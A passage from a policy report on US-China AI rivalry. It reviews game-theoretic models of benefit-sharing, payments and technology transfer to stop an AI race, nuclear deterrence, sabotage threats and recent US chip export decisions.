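Security guarantees address the trailing state's main fear more directly. Justen mentions American protection in a war, technology that favours defence, and assurances about the treatment of other states' party leaders. American protection would mean little to China, which would want limits on the United States instead.

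*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such limits believable. Some measures would make it costly to break a promise. Others, which the paper calls "foreclosure guarantees", would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten an adversary's survival. The cost of breaking a promise is hard to set, because sums that look very large today might seem trivial after rapid AI growth. For example, a deposit worth 5 per cent of the leader's yearly income would be worth only 0.05 per cent once that income had grown 100-fold. Intentions can also change, as Mearsheimer warned. A foreclosure guarantee depends less on money and goodwill, but a leader that gave one would no longer have full military dominance.

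A state's role in decisions about AI can range from a place on an ethics working group to a veto over new systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led partnership in which allies would contribute money, chip factories and skilled people. It lists joint decision-making and the sharing of access and benefits among the disadvantages of including allies. If sharing decisions with Britain or Canada is a disadvantage for Washington, sharing them with China would presumably be a much greater one.

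### The line between benefit and power

Justen uses "benefit-sharing" more narrowly than this report does, for sharing that does not significantly change the balance of power between the provider and the recipient. He uses "power-sharing" for sharing that makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the provider. His examples of power-sharing include giving the recipient the leader's most advanced models in a form it can run itself, offensive military technology, or a veto over important decisions.

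Because of the commitment problem, Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might even attack American data centres first. He describes offering wealth in return for accepting military dominance as benefit-sharing without power-sharing, and expects this to be too little for a rival asked to give up its own programme.

How much a shared benefit affects relative power depends on both the benefit and who receives it. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips are of limited use to a country without the engineers and data to exploit them. A shipment that would help a poor country's universities might therefore significantly strengthen China if it went there instead. Some benefits have little effect on relative power, whoever receives them. For example, the United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects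 in space so that satellites do not collide.

Sharing can also increase the leader's power. A recipient might have to agree not to develop competing models, or to use only the provider's cloud services. A recipient that planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the leader withdrew them. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign aid, another field in which the United States and China compete for influence. Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that benefit-sharing will strengthen both powers and leave poorer countries dependent on one or the other. A direct rival would face such dependence in addition to the military gap.

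### The argument from abundance

Some writers think rivals will care less about how they divide wealth once there is vastly more of it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say that AI-accelerated research could produce enough material abundance to give everyone a lifestyle today's billionaires would envy. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) considers what such abundance would mean for conflict. He assumes that the value of wealth to its owner is logarithmic, meaning each doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

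Suppose that two equal states can share the gains from growth equally, or one of them can try to seize 90 per cent of the new total. If the attempt fails, the conflict destroys the growth and leaves that state with what it has today. The table shows how likely success must be to make the attempt worthwhile. (The figures illustrate Drexler's reasoning and do not come from his article.)

| Growth of total wealth | Chance needed if each doubling counts the same | Chance needed if each unit counts the same |
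|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 29% |
| 10-fold | 80% | 53% |
| 100-fold | 89% | 55% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% | 56% |

If the total grows by half, a state that values each doubling of its wealth equally would take the risk with a 41 per cent chance of success. If the total grows 1,000-fold, half of it is so much that the state would need to be almost certain of success.

Drexler acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also says that one state's resources need not threaten another's security, because defences can be stable even when wealth is very unequal. He does not defend this claim in the article itself, and it is the first part of his argument that a neorealist would dispute.

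*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. In its example, each country has 10 units of resources and an even chance of achieving dominance, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, this gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to take about 5,000 each. They would still prefer an equal split if the odds were uneven, as long as neither had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. The expected gain from a deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer, which is an argument for making one early.

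The same calculation implies that a great power with an even chance of taking everything would settle for slightly more than 1 per cent and leave the rest to its rival. It could hardly defend such a small share. Forethought does not recommend this division. Its ideas for enforcement include measures that go well beyond a wealth transfer, such as having both powers grow in step so that neither can dominate, and jointly building a force, controlled by AI systems, to uphold the terms.

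Growth can also encourage conflict. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) models two sides that own shares of a total. In each round, each side can either enlarge the total or try to enlarge its own share. Suppose, for illustration, that a side can add 10 to the total or take an extra 5 per cent of it. A side that owns half gains 5 by adding 10, but once the total has passed about 100, it gains more by taking. Eventually both sides fight over their shares and growth stops. Patience does not prevent this, because a side that stops cooperating keeps what it took.

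The two arguments rest on different assumptions about risk. For Drexler, an attempt to seize more may fail and destroy the gains. In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, a side that takes more while the other is still cooperating does so without risk. Diminishing returns give a state reason to avoid gambles but not to refuse a larger share that carries no risk. Abundance might therefore discourage a trailing state from entering an uncertain race but do much less to restrain a dominant leader that could safely stop sharing.

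### A smaller share of a much richer world

Suppose a trailing state has 20 per cent of the world's income today, and AI will make the world 100 times as rich. The leader offers the trailing state 10 per cent of the future total if it leaves the race. If it races instead, it has an even chance of ending up with 50 per cent or 1 per cent.

| Outcome | Share of world income | Income compared with today | Logarithm of that multiple |
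|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | 10% | 50 times | 3.91 |
| Race and win | 50% | 250 times | 5.52 |
| Race and lose | 1% | 5 times | 1.61 |
| Race, on average | 25.5% | 127.5 times | 3.57 |

The state should accept if it judges the outcome by the logarithm of its income, which is 3.91 if it accepts and 3.57 if it races. It should race if it judges by its average share of the world total, which is 25.5 per cent if it races and 10 per cent if it accepts. To prefer the race, it would need a 59 per cent chance of winning under the first measure but only 18 per cent under the second.

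A state might race without being concerned about relative gains. The world total is the same in every outcome, so a state that cared only about its own income and did not mind risk would also race. The 100-fold growth does not affect the ranking by logarithm, because without it every income in the table would be 100 times smaller and the offer would still be ahead by 0.35. Growth does change how the outcomes compare with today, since the state would be richer than it is now even if it lost the race. Without growth, accepting the offer would halve the state's income and losing would cut it to a twentieth.

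Drexler notes that the logarithm probably understates how quickly people lose interest in more money, since most would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a fortune. This strengthens the case for accepting an income 50 times today's, but it also makes losing the race less frightening, because five times today's income might satisfy most of the population's wants. A government would then have less reason to decide on the basis of money and more reason to think about security and rank. Abundance could therefore weaken the motive for greed but also make a payment less persuasive.

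If the state's main concern is security, its choice between the offer and the race depends on how large a share of world income it needs to deter the leader. Suppose it may spend the payment on defence. The offer is certain to keep it safe if 5 per cent is enough, but certain to leave it exposed if it needs 15 per cent. Racing gives it an even chance of safety in either case. The share it needs depends on whether older nuclear forces can still deter a much richer opponent.

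### When a payment becomes power

Justen concedes that very lucrative, irrevocable payments to another state start to look like power-sharing. In the example, the trailing state's 10 per cent would be ten times the world's income today. If it spent a tenth of that on weapons and AI, it would be spending as much as the whole world now earns. The leader could still outspend it, but a deterrent might cost much less than matching the leader. If the cost of a deterrent rose more slowly than the payments, the leader would be funding a deterrent that ended its dominance.

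Yearly payments would give the leader some protection, because it could stop them if the trailing state rearmed. To make the income irrevocable, the leader would have to hand over the assets that produced it. In the example, where the trailing state receives 1,000 units a year out of a world income of 10,000, assets returning 5 per cent would have to be worth 20,000, or two years of world income. They would probably include factories, energy supplies and shares in AI companies. The leader could seize any assets that stayed in its territory, so the income would be irrevocable only if they were out of its reach, and the trailing state would then control a large part of the productive economy.

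A leader therefore also worries about relative gains. It would prefer to give modest benefits that it could monitor and easily withdraw, whereas the trailing state would want large ones that it could spend freely and keep. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. Justen adds that generous rewards for slowing down could lead states to accelerate their AI programmes to gain bargaining power. If the United States paid China to stop, other countries might start programmes in the hope of a similar offer.

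The leader could compromise by sharing goods that are hard to turn into weapons, such as medicines or cleaner energy, but these could still free up money for the trailing state's military. If the leader covered 50 units of the trailing state's health spending, that state's government could move the 50 it saved to its armed forces. The leader could demand a limit on military spending and send inspectors to check it, but the trailing state would then be unable to use its new wealth to defend itself.

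## Models of paying a rival to leave an AI race

How long a leader keeps paying its rival depends on what it still has to fear from that rival. Stafford and Trager derived this mathematically in a 2022 working paper marked preliminary. Their model has two states, like most later models of AI races. The loser continues to suffer from its defeat, which makes the model directly relevant to military dominance.

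### A race with a prize and a penalty

In each period, each state decides whether to do AI research, which costs 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery, which adds one unit to the state's stock of AI knowledge. The gap is the leader's stock minus its rival's. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, but neither state knows how far away it is. The breakthrough ends the race, and in every period afterward the winner collects a prize and the loser bears a cost.

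Research can also cause an accident, which harms both states equally, whichever one caused it. Two states doing research cause about twice as many accidents as one. Using knowledge received from the leader carries no such risk, because the leader has already tested it.

Ordinary AI knowledge is also valuable before the breakthrough. The two states split the benefit of whatever both know, and the leader keeps all the benefit of what it alone knows. Sharing one unit therefore moves half of that unit's benefit from the leader to the trailing state.

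Stafford and Trager examine a deal in which the trailing state (the "laggard" in their paper) does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share the final discovery, which brings the breakthrough. If either side breaks the terms, both race from then on.

In their main numerical case, research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough. A unit of ordinary knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, while the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each state values the next period at 95 per cent of the present one. With these values, the deal holds only if the gap is exactly 2. At a gap of 1 the trailing state breaks it, and at 3 or more the leader does.

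The table shows why. Its figures follow from the model's rules and are not in the working paper. They measure each state's future gains and losses relative to what it would have if all research stopped. Just after a discovery, the leader chooses whether to share an older unit or keep everything and face a race.

| Gap | Trailing state's chance of winning a race | Trailing state: deal | Trailing state: race | Leader: share | Leader: withhold |
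|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 37.2 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 37.2 | 36.3 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 37.2 | 37.7 |

The deal is worth the same to the trailing state however far behind it is. It receives technology worth about 35, which roughly offsets its loss from the leader's certain victory, and the remaining loss comes from the leader's accidents. When it is only one step behind, the trailing state prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. The leader is more tempted to withhold technology as its lead grows, because withholding a unit always saves it the same amount while its risk of losing shrinks.

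Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect", since the gap must be neither too small nor too large. They also find cases in which any large enough gap prevents a race. If ordinary AI knowledge brings little benefit, a state that is far behind stops research without being offered anything. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share technology even with a competitor that has no chance of winning, to prevent more of them.

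### How much the loser's cost matters

When Stafford and Trager lower the harm of losing the race from 4 to 1, the deal fails whatever the gap between the two states. The trailing state would accept it even when only one step behind, because losing would do it little harm. But losing would also do the leader little harm, so the leader prefers to keep its discoveries and risk losing.

The same rules give the range of costs at which both sides would keep the deal, with everything else as in the main case.

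| Gap | Loser's cost per period at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 to 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.1 to 12.4 |
| 4 | 8.8 to 24.2 |

The worse defeat would be for the trailing state, the further behind it has to be before it will accept the deal. If defeat is a loss of 10, for example, it would race from two steps behind and accept from three. If it regarded defeat as infinitely bad, it would not accept at any gap, because even a tiny chance of winning would be worth more than any amount of technology. Whether China would accept therefore depends more on whether its leaders would see second place as a loss of 2 or of 200 than on how far behind they are.

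Stafford and Trager may also understate how bad defeat would be. In their model, the loser keeps its income from ordinary AI knowledge forever, but a leader with full military dominance might take that income away. If the trailing state expected this, the technology it received would be worth much less to it, and it would accept a deal only from a weaker position or not at all. The two states in the model also have no armed forces. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a technology leader and a developing country that both arm themselves, and in which the leader can transfer technology with both civilian and military uses.

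The main case assumes that each side can see what the other is doing. In one extension, the trailing state can do research in secret, but using its discoveries openly would expose it, and so would an accident. In another, the trailing state cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule. That deal can collapse by bad luck, because a leader that makes no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to share, and the trailing state cannot tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager still find parameter values at which the agreement holds in each version. Monitoring would make an agreement easier, but one is sometimes possible without it.

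### How payments unravel

In another extension of their model, Stafford and Trager have the leader pay the trailing state not to do research, without sharing any knowledge. In many cases neither side will begin such an arrangement, even though it would seem simpler than sharing technology and safer for the leader.

The leader keeps making discoveries and the trailing state does not, so the gap widens. A wider gap makes a race less dangerous for the leader, which lowers the most it would pay to avoid one. At some point the trailing state may be so far behind that it would not race even if the payments stopped, and the leader can then stop paying at no risk.

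Suppose, for illustration, that this point comes at a gap of 5. When the gap is 4, the next discovery will end the payments. If the leader makes a discovery in nine periods out of ten, the trailing state can expect little more than one further payment. If each payment is worth 5 and its remaining chance in the race is worth 20, it will start racing now. The leader can foresee this at a gap of 3, where paying would delay the race by only a period or so, so it stops paying at 3. The trailing state, expecting to lose its income at 3, starts racing at 2. The same reasoning carries back to the first day, so the two sides never sign an agreement.

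The argument depends on how quickly the leader makes discoveries. If it made only one every 20 periods on average, the trailing state at a gap of 4 could expect about 20 more payments, worth 100 before any discount for delay. Both states would then keep the bargain. Stafford and Trager find that payments fail but sharing succeeds when ordinary AI advances come quickly and the breakthrough is probably a long way off. Sharing survives fast progress because the gap stays the same, so the leader has as much to fear from a race in the tenth year as in the first.

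Paying everything at the start doesn't help, because the rival could take the money and keep racing. The leader might pay in instalments as the rival closed its laboratories, but each closure would weaken the rival's ability to insist on the next instalment. This is the commitment problem again, and here the passage of time alone makes it worse.

### Where money works and technology does not

Stafford and Trager also find cases in which both kinds of deal hold, and others in which only payments do. Their main case can serve as an example of the payments-only kind. At a gap of 3 the leader will not share technology, but under the model's rules a payment of 3 per period would hold at that gap and at every larger one. Ordinary AI knowledge is so valuable in this case that the trailing state would keep doing research however far it fell behind, and each discovery it made would take income from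 the leader. The leader therefore always has a reason to pay it not to do research.

This suggests that in a real bargain, payments might last if the trailing state could still return to the field after twenty years without advanced AI research and take markets from the leader, but would probably stop if it could do nothing in response. Keeping its universities and chip factories open might protect its income better than a more strongly worded treaty.

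Deals based on payments are less vulnerable to unexpected events than deals based on technology. A trailing state that receives technology is always close enough to rejoin the race, for example after a change of government. Stafford and Trager note that payments make this less likely because the gap widens. The leader would see this as more stable, but a trailing state that feared the leader would see it as losing its last protection.

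Even where payments work, they last only until the breakthrough. In the example, the trailing state would receive 3 per period for 25 periods on average and then bear a cost of 4 per period forever. It accepts because the likely result of racing is worse. The model does not require the leader to share the wealth that the breakthrough creates, which is what most proposals promise.

### Why a shared disaster may not stop anyone

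Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the danger of a catastrophe may have no effect on either side's willingness to settle. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human mental work. The first to deploy a safe system takes most or all of the prize, while an unsafe system brings disaster on both players.

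As an illustration of Tan's formulas, suppose the prize is 60, the system has an even chance of being safe, a disaster means a loss of 100 for each player, and the deployment cost is 10. Deploying first is worth (0.5 × 60) − (0.5 × 100) − 10 = −30, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −(0.5 × 100) = −50. A player who expects the rival to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects a loss. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000, the values would be −480 and −500, and the advantage of going first would still be 20, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same in both cases and cancels out.

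With these numbers, each player will rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment is not worthwhile in itself until the prize reaches 120. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region", and it grows with the size of the disaster. Someone deciding on behalf of both countries would count the damage to both and wait for a prize of 220.

The loser's share of the prize can close the gap. If the loser is sure of a share *S*, going first brings a smaller advantage, and a large enough share delays deployment until the prize is worth 220. Tan's formula gives the required share as

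*S* = (1 − *π*)*D* ÷ (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

where *π* is the chance that the system is safe, *D* is the cost of the disaster to each player and *I* is the cost of deployment. In the example it is 50 ÷ 110, or about 45 per cent. If the disaster cost 10, the share would be 25 per cent, and if it cost 1,000, 49.5 per cent. The more dangerous the technology, the closer the division has to come to an equal one. When the shares are equal, nobody has a reason to hurry.

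This is much more than governments usually give away, but the harder problem is who would enforce it. Tan suggests a treaty that redistributes the winner's income afterwards, on the model of the Windfall Clause. But the race is dangerous because Tan expects the winner to dominate the loser in every field, and such a winner could keep the loser's 45 per cent. The result shows how large a share would stop the race if both players believed the loser would receive it, but not how to make them believe that.

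Each player may also think its own system is safer than its rival's. The loss from a disaster then no longer cancels out when a state compares going first with letting its rival go first. If a state puts its own chance of safety at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40, going first is worth an extra tenth of that loss, so a worse disaster gives the state more reason to hurry. The same belief would raise the amount it would pay its rival to stay out.

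### What the rival does if you wait

Tan's conclusion assumes that a rival will deploy if the first player does not. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation instead model two players who have not yet begun to race. By Tan's account, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from an unsafe system exceeds the advantage of moving first.

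Tan's own example can reconcile the two results. If both players hold back, each gets 0, whereas deploying against a rival that holds back gives −30, so a player who trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. Both would rather hold back together, but neither wants to hold back while the other deploys. If the disaster cost only 20, deploying would be worth 10 even against a rival that held back, and the players would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A greater danger can therefore make an agreement possible but does not guarantee one. The leader may then need to reassure its rival more than it needs to pay it.

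Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about a moratorium (an agreed halt) on developing superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses or races. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and still wins keeps control. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth between 0 and 1. The result depends mainly on how harmful losing control would be. If the harm is small, both states race, and if it is very large, both pause. In between, each may pause only if it trusts the other to pause, or the leader may pause while the trailing state tries to overtake it.

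A payment could do most in that last case. Suppose the leader would have a 95 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and losing control would be three times as bad as winning is good. The leader pauses whatever its rival does. The trailing state races if losing is worth nothing to it, because a pause by the leader is its best chance to catch up. By the paper's formulas, promising the trailing state about 11 per cent of the prize would be enough to make it pause too.

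Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly recognise how much harm losing control of AI would do. They cite expert warnings since 2023, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, and the AI safety institutes several governments founded. These are evidence of concern, but a government can sign a declaration or fund an institute without slowing its own laboratories.

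### Slowing down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine whether two competitors could slow down without one paying the other. They wrote in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. They model companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and the chance of a disaster that would end both companies' profits rises as the more capable company moves further ahead of that research.

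The model has three ranges of risk. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Under restraint, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research slows down and lets the follower catch up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research.

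This reverses the bargain that Stafford and Trager study, in which a technology deal keeps the gap constant and a wealth transfer widens it. Here the gap closes, so a trailing state would find the bargain much easier to accept and a leader that wanted military dominance would find it much harder.

In the model, stronger rivalry can make restraint possible at lower levels of danger. A company's income rises with its own progress at one rate and falls with its rival's progress at another. If the first rate is 2 and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, restraint can hold once a measure of the danger reaches 0.5 when the second rate is 1, and 0.25 when it is 1.5. When each side's progress largely cancels the other's, both gain little by racing, so they have less to lose by slowing down. Concern about a rival's gains therefore need not prevent an agreement. But it makes a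 head start more valuable, and if each company can hide its newest systems for long enough, restraint fails in the middle range.

An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models competitors that cannot restart once they stop. If each immediately sees when the other stops, they stop at a definite point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster. When each side thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every possible outcome is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm, because each side is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

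Information about rivals' capabilities can also make a race either safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model races in which states know their rivals' strength and races in which they do not. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut back drastically on safety to win when they learn that they are close. Knowing rivals' strength reduces the risk overall unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Inspections under an AI bargain could therefore be dangerous if they revealed that the two sides were almost level.

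### What the models leave out of defeat

None of these models contains a term like Grieco's *k*. Their players care about their own income, safety and survival, and a rival's success matters to them because it affects these. They resemble Powell's states more than Grieco's. How much losing the race harms a state then has most of the role that *k* had in the older debate, and the models differ greatly in how they represent this harm.

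| Model | What defeat costs the loser |
|---|---|
| Stafford and Trager | A cost in every later period, four times the winner's prize in the main case |
| Tan | The missed prize, with no further loss |
| Roussel and colleagues | At worst the whole prize, so the loser is left with nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Income that falls as the rival advances but never below zero |

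Tan describes the second player as losing its sovereignty when the rival succeeds, but gives it a payoff of zero, the same as if nobody had built the system. Roussel and colleagues also assign zero to the most complete defeat. That value is probably too mild for a state with reason to fear conquest, and it has a large effect on the price of a settlement, as the example of the leader with a 95% chance of winning shows.

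| Value of defeat to the trailing state (winning = 1) | Share of the prize needed to make it pause |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| −0.5 | 38% |
| −1 | 66% |

The formulas come from Roussel and colleagues, but the values of defeat here are below their limit of zero, and the payment comes out of the winner's prize. In Tan's model, a further loss has a similar effect. If the loser lost 40 as well as missing the prize of 60, it would have to receive two thirds of the prize for neither side to gain by going first. Dividing the money equally would no longer be enough, because the winner would be safe as well as having half the money.

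In Tan's model, a much larger prize would bring the required share back towards a half, because the loss of 40 would be small by comparison. This gives some support to the view that abundance will make agreement easier, but only if the loss stays the same size. A state that becomes far richer may have more to lose from being at another state's mercy.

Hostility can change how the trailing state behaves as well as the payment it would need to leave the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high, a capable trailing state has more reason to risk using an unsafe system, and to prevent this a leader would have to offer it more than it would offer a friendlier rival.

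### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

How much China would lose by being defeated depends largely on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. Tan assumes that they would not, because a successful AGI would give its owner complete dominance and leave the loser unable to retaliate. This is the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Tan's race therefore lacks the restraint of a nuclear standoff, where a player that waits survives, so the damage a war would do holds both sides back.

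The fear that technology could make nuclear forces vulnerable is older than the race for advanced AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate missiles and better sensors were already making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. AI could search satellite images for mobile launchers or pick out a submarine's sound from ocean noise.

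Fearon (2025) expected countermeasures to frustrate these methods. A state can build more launchers, move them more often, or surround them with decoys. The attacker has to succeed against almost all the launchers at once, and it cannot rehearse.

Suppose a state has 60 nuclear missiles on separate launchers, and the attacker destroys each with the same probability. The table gives the chance that none survives, if success against one does not affect the others.

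| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none survives | Launchers surviving on average |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3 |
| 99% | 55% | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 0.06 |

At 95 per cent, the attacker would very probably lose at least one city unless its missile defences stopped the surviving missiles. Few governments would accept that to take something they could buy. The attacker would need a nearly perfect strike, and the defender could cut the 55 per cent to about 30 by doubling its launchers.

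However, the launchers may not fail independently. If an AI system broke into the network that carries the order to fire, it could make every missile useless at once, however many there were. The strongest argument against Fearon's view is therefore that AI might disable command systems or find a method nobody has yet thought of, rather than that it might get better at finding launchers. The strongest reply is that an attacker could not be sure such a method would work until it had attacked and put its own cities at risk. Submarine commanders who can fire without a new order, or ageing equipment with no network connection, might be enough to leave the attacker unsure.

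Neither side can settle this with current evidence. The trailing state's assessment affects both parties to a bargain. A state confident in its deterrent would regard second place as a loss of income and influence, and might accept a fairly small payment to leave the race. But the leader would have less reason to pay, because being overtaken would not expose it to conquest either. The result is the same in Stafford and Trager's case where the loser's cost is low. The trailing state is ready to agree, but the leader does not pursue a deal.

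Doubt about whether the deterrent will survive is probably more dangerous than confidence either way. Stafford and Trager mention the concern that software that makes it easier to destroy another state's nuclear forces could encourage a first strike in a crisis. The trailing state would also have reason to act earlier, while its weapons still worked.

### Sabotage

In most of these models, the trailing state can either compete or stand aside. In reality, it could also try to damage the leader's programme, and Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on that threat. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would be less likely to start a wider war.

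The option of sabotage improves the trailing state's alternative to a settlement, so the leader would have to pay it more to leave the race. It may also make the payments last longer. In Stafford and Trager's model, payments break down because the trailing state's threat to resume research weakens as the gap widens. The threat to cut a power line or corrupt a training run does not depend on having good AI researchers, and a state that had left the race twenty years earlier might still be able to carry it out. Stafford and Trager leave sabotage for future work, but wealth transfers might hold in more cases in a model that included it.

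The trailing state's threat of sabotage has to be believable. Suppose the state would lose 400 by submitting to a dominant leader, and 50 from retaliation if it attempted sabotage. If sabotage failed 60 per cent of the time, the expected loss from trying it would be 50 + (0.6 × 400) = 290, which is better than submitting. If it failed 90 per cent of the time, the expected loss would be 410, and submitting would be better. The leader could stop paying once its defences pushed the failure rate above 87.5 per cent. An advanced AI system might help it do that, so the threat could stop being believable soon after the breakthrough, when the trailing state needed it most.

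The trailing state also has to know when to act. Satellites can easily spot a data centre, but they cannot reveal what its computers are learning. If the decisive advance came from a better method rather than a larger machine, the leader might not need a new building. The trailing state could then strike too late, or attack a project that posed no threat.

Inspections would help with this, but they could also provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. Tan expects reliable monitoring to stabilise a race in its early years and destabilise it near the end, when a state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence or strike the rival's data centres. Tan proposes combining inspections with a guaranteed share of the prize, so that the trailing state would have something to lose by attacking. A state that feared for its survival would also need some protection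 that the leader could not later withdraw.

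## How states have acted over AI chips and models

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader chooses whether to share technology and the trailing state chooses whether to keep racing. Since 2022 the United States and China have faced similar choices over the chips used to train and run advanced AI systems. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and Chinese companies want to buy them. A sale brings money to the United States and computing power to China. We can therefore learn something about what each government will give up for its relative position by looking at whether Washington allows the sale and whether Beijing lets the chips in.

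### From the largest possible lead to a 25 per cent charge

For years American officials tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies and allowed exports of older products. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that this approach was no longer enough. Because so much else depended on advanced chips, he argued, the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred exports to China of the most capable AI chips and of advanced equipment for making them.

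Sullivan's aim went further than Grieco's theory, in which a state mainly wants to avoid losing ground. A state that only wanted to keep its place could sell a chip whenever the sale left the gap unchanged, but one that wanted the largest possible lead would refuse if refusing widened the gap. Officials defended the controls by arguing that the chips could serve Chinese weapons programmes as well as businesses. Opponents replied that the controls would make American companies lose a very large market to Chinese chipmakers.

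Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just under the limits. Washington lowered the limits in 2023, and Nvidia brought out an even slower chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, reversed the decision in July, and in August agreed with Nvidia that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. In December 2025, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip.

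In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). China could receive at most one chip for every two that went to customers in the United States, and sales could not reduce the supply available to Americans. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, which were subject to a 25 per cent tariff on entering the country.

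The cap is a regulatory limit on relative gains. Once China reaches it, Chinese purchases can grow only if American purchases grow by twice as much. The choice of chip follows similar reasoning. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and Trump never agreed to sell the Blackwell chips in between. Washington had in effect returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected.

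### What Washington wanted in return

Supporters of the sales defended them on strategic grounds, rather than as a trade of position for money. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this argument, Chinese engineers who build on Nvidia's software will find it hard to switch, so the United States accepts a smaller lead now to keep some influence over China's AI industry later.

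The 25 per cent charge fits this argument badly. A government that wanted Chinese firms to depend on American chips would want cheap chips, and a tariff either raises their price or cuts Nvidia's profit. The charge makes more sense if officials wanted revenue, or wanted to show voters that the country was getting something for the sale.

But the tariff raised little money. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips under licence in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the whole amount, the US government collected about $600 million, roughly 0.05 per cent of its total quarterly revenue. Washington is unlikely to have given up an important part of its lead for that sum alone.

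Trump may have allowed H200 sales to China to protect American access to rare earths, metals that American makers of cars, electronics and weapons can hardly do without. China announced tight controls on rare earth exports in October 2025 and suspended them after Trump and Xi met. The H200 decision came a few weeks later. If the two were connected, the United States gave up part of its lead in chips because China could hurt it by restricting rare earths. That would fit Krasner's account of bargaining power better than it would fit a preference for money.

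The administration also seems to have hurried. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced.

### How Beijing rationed the chips

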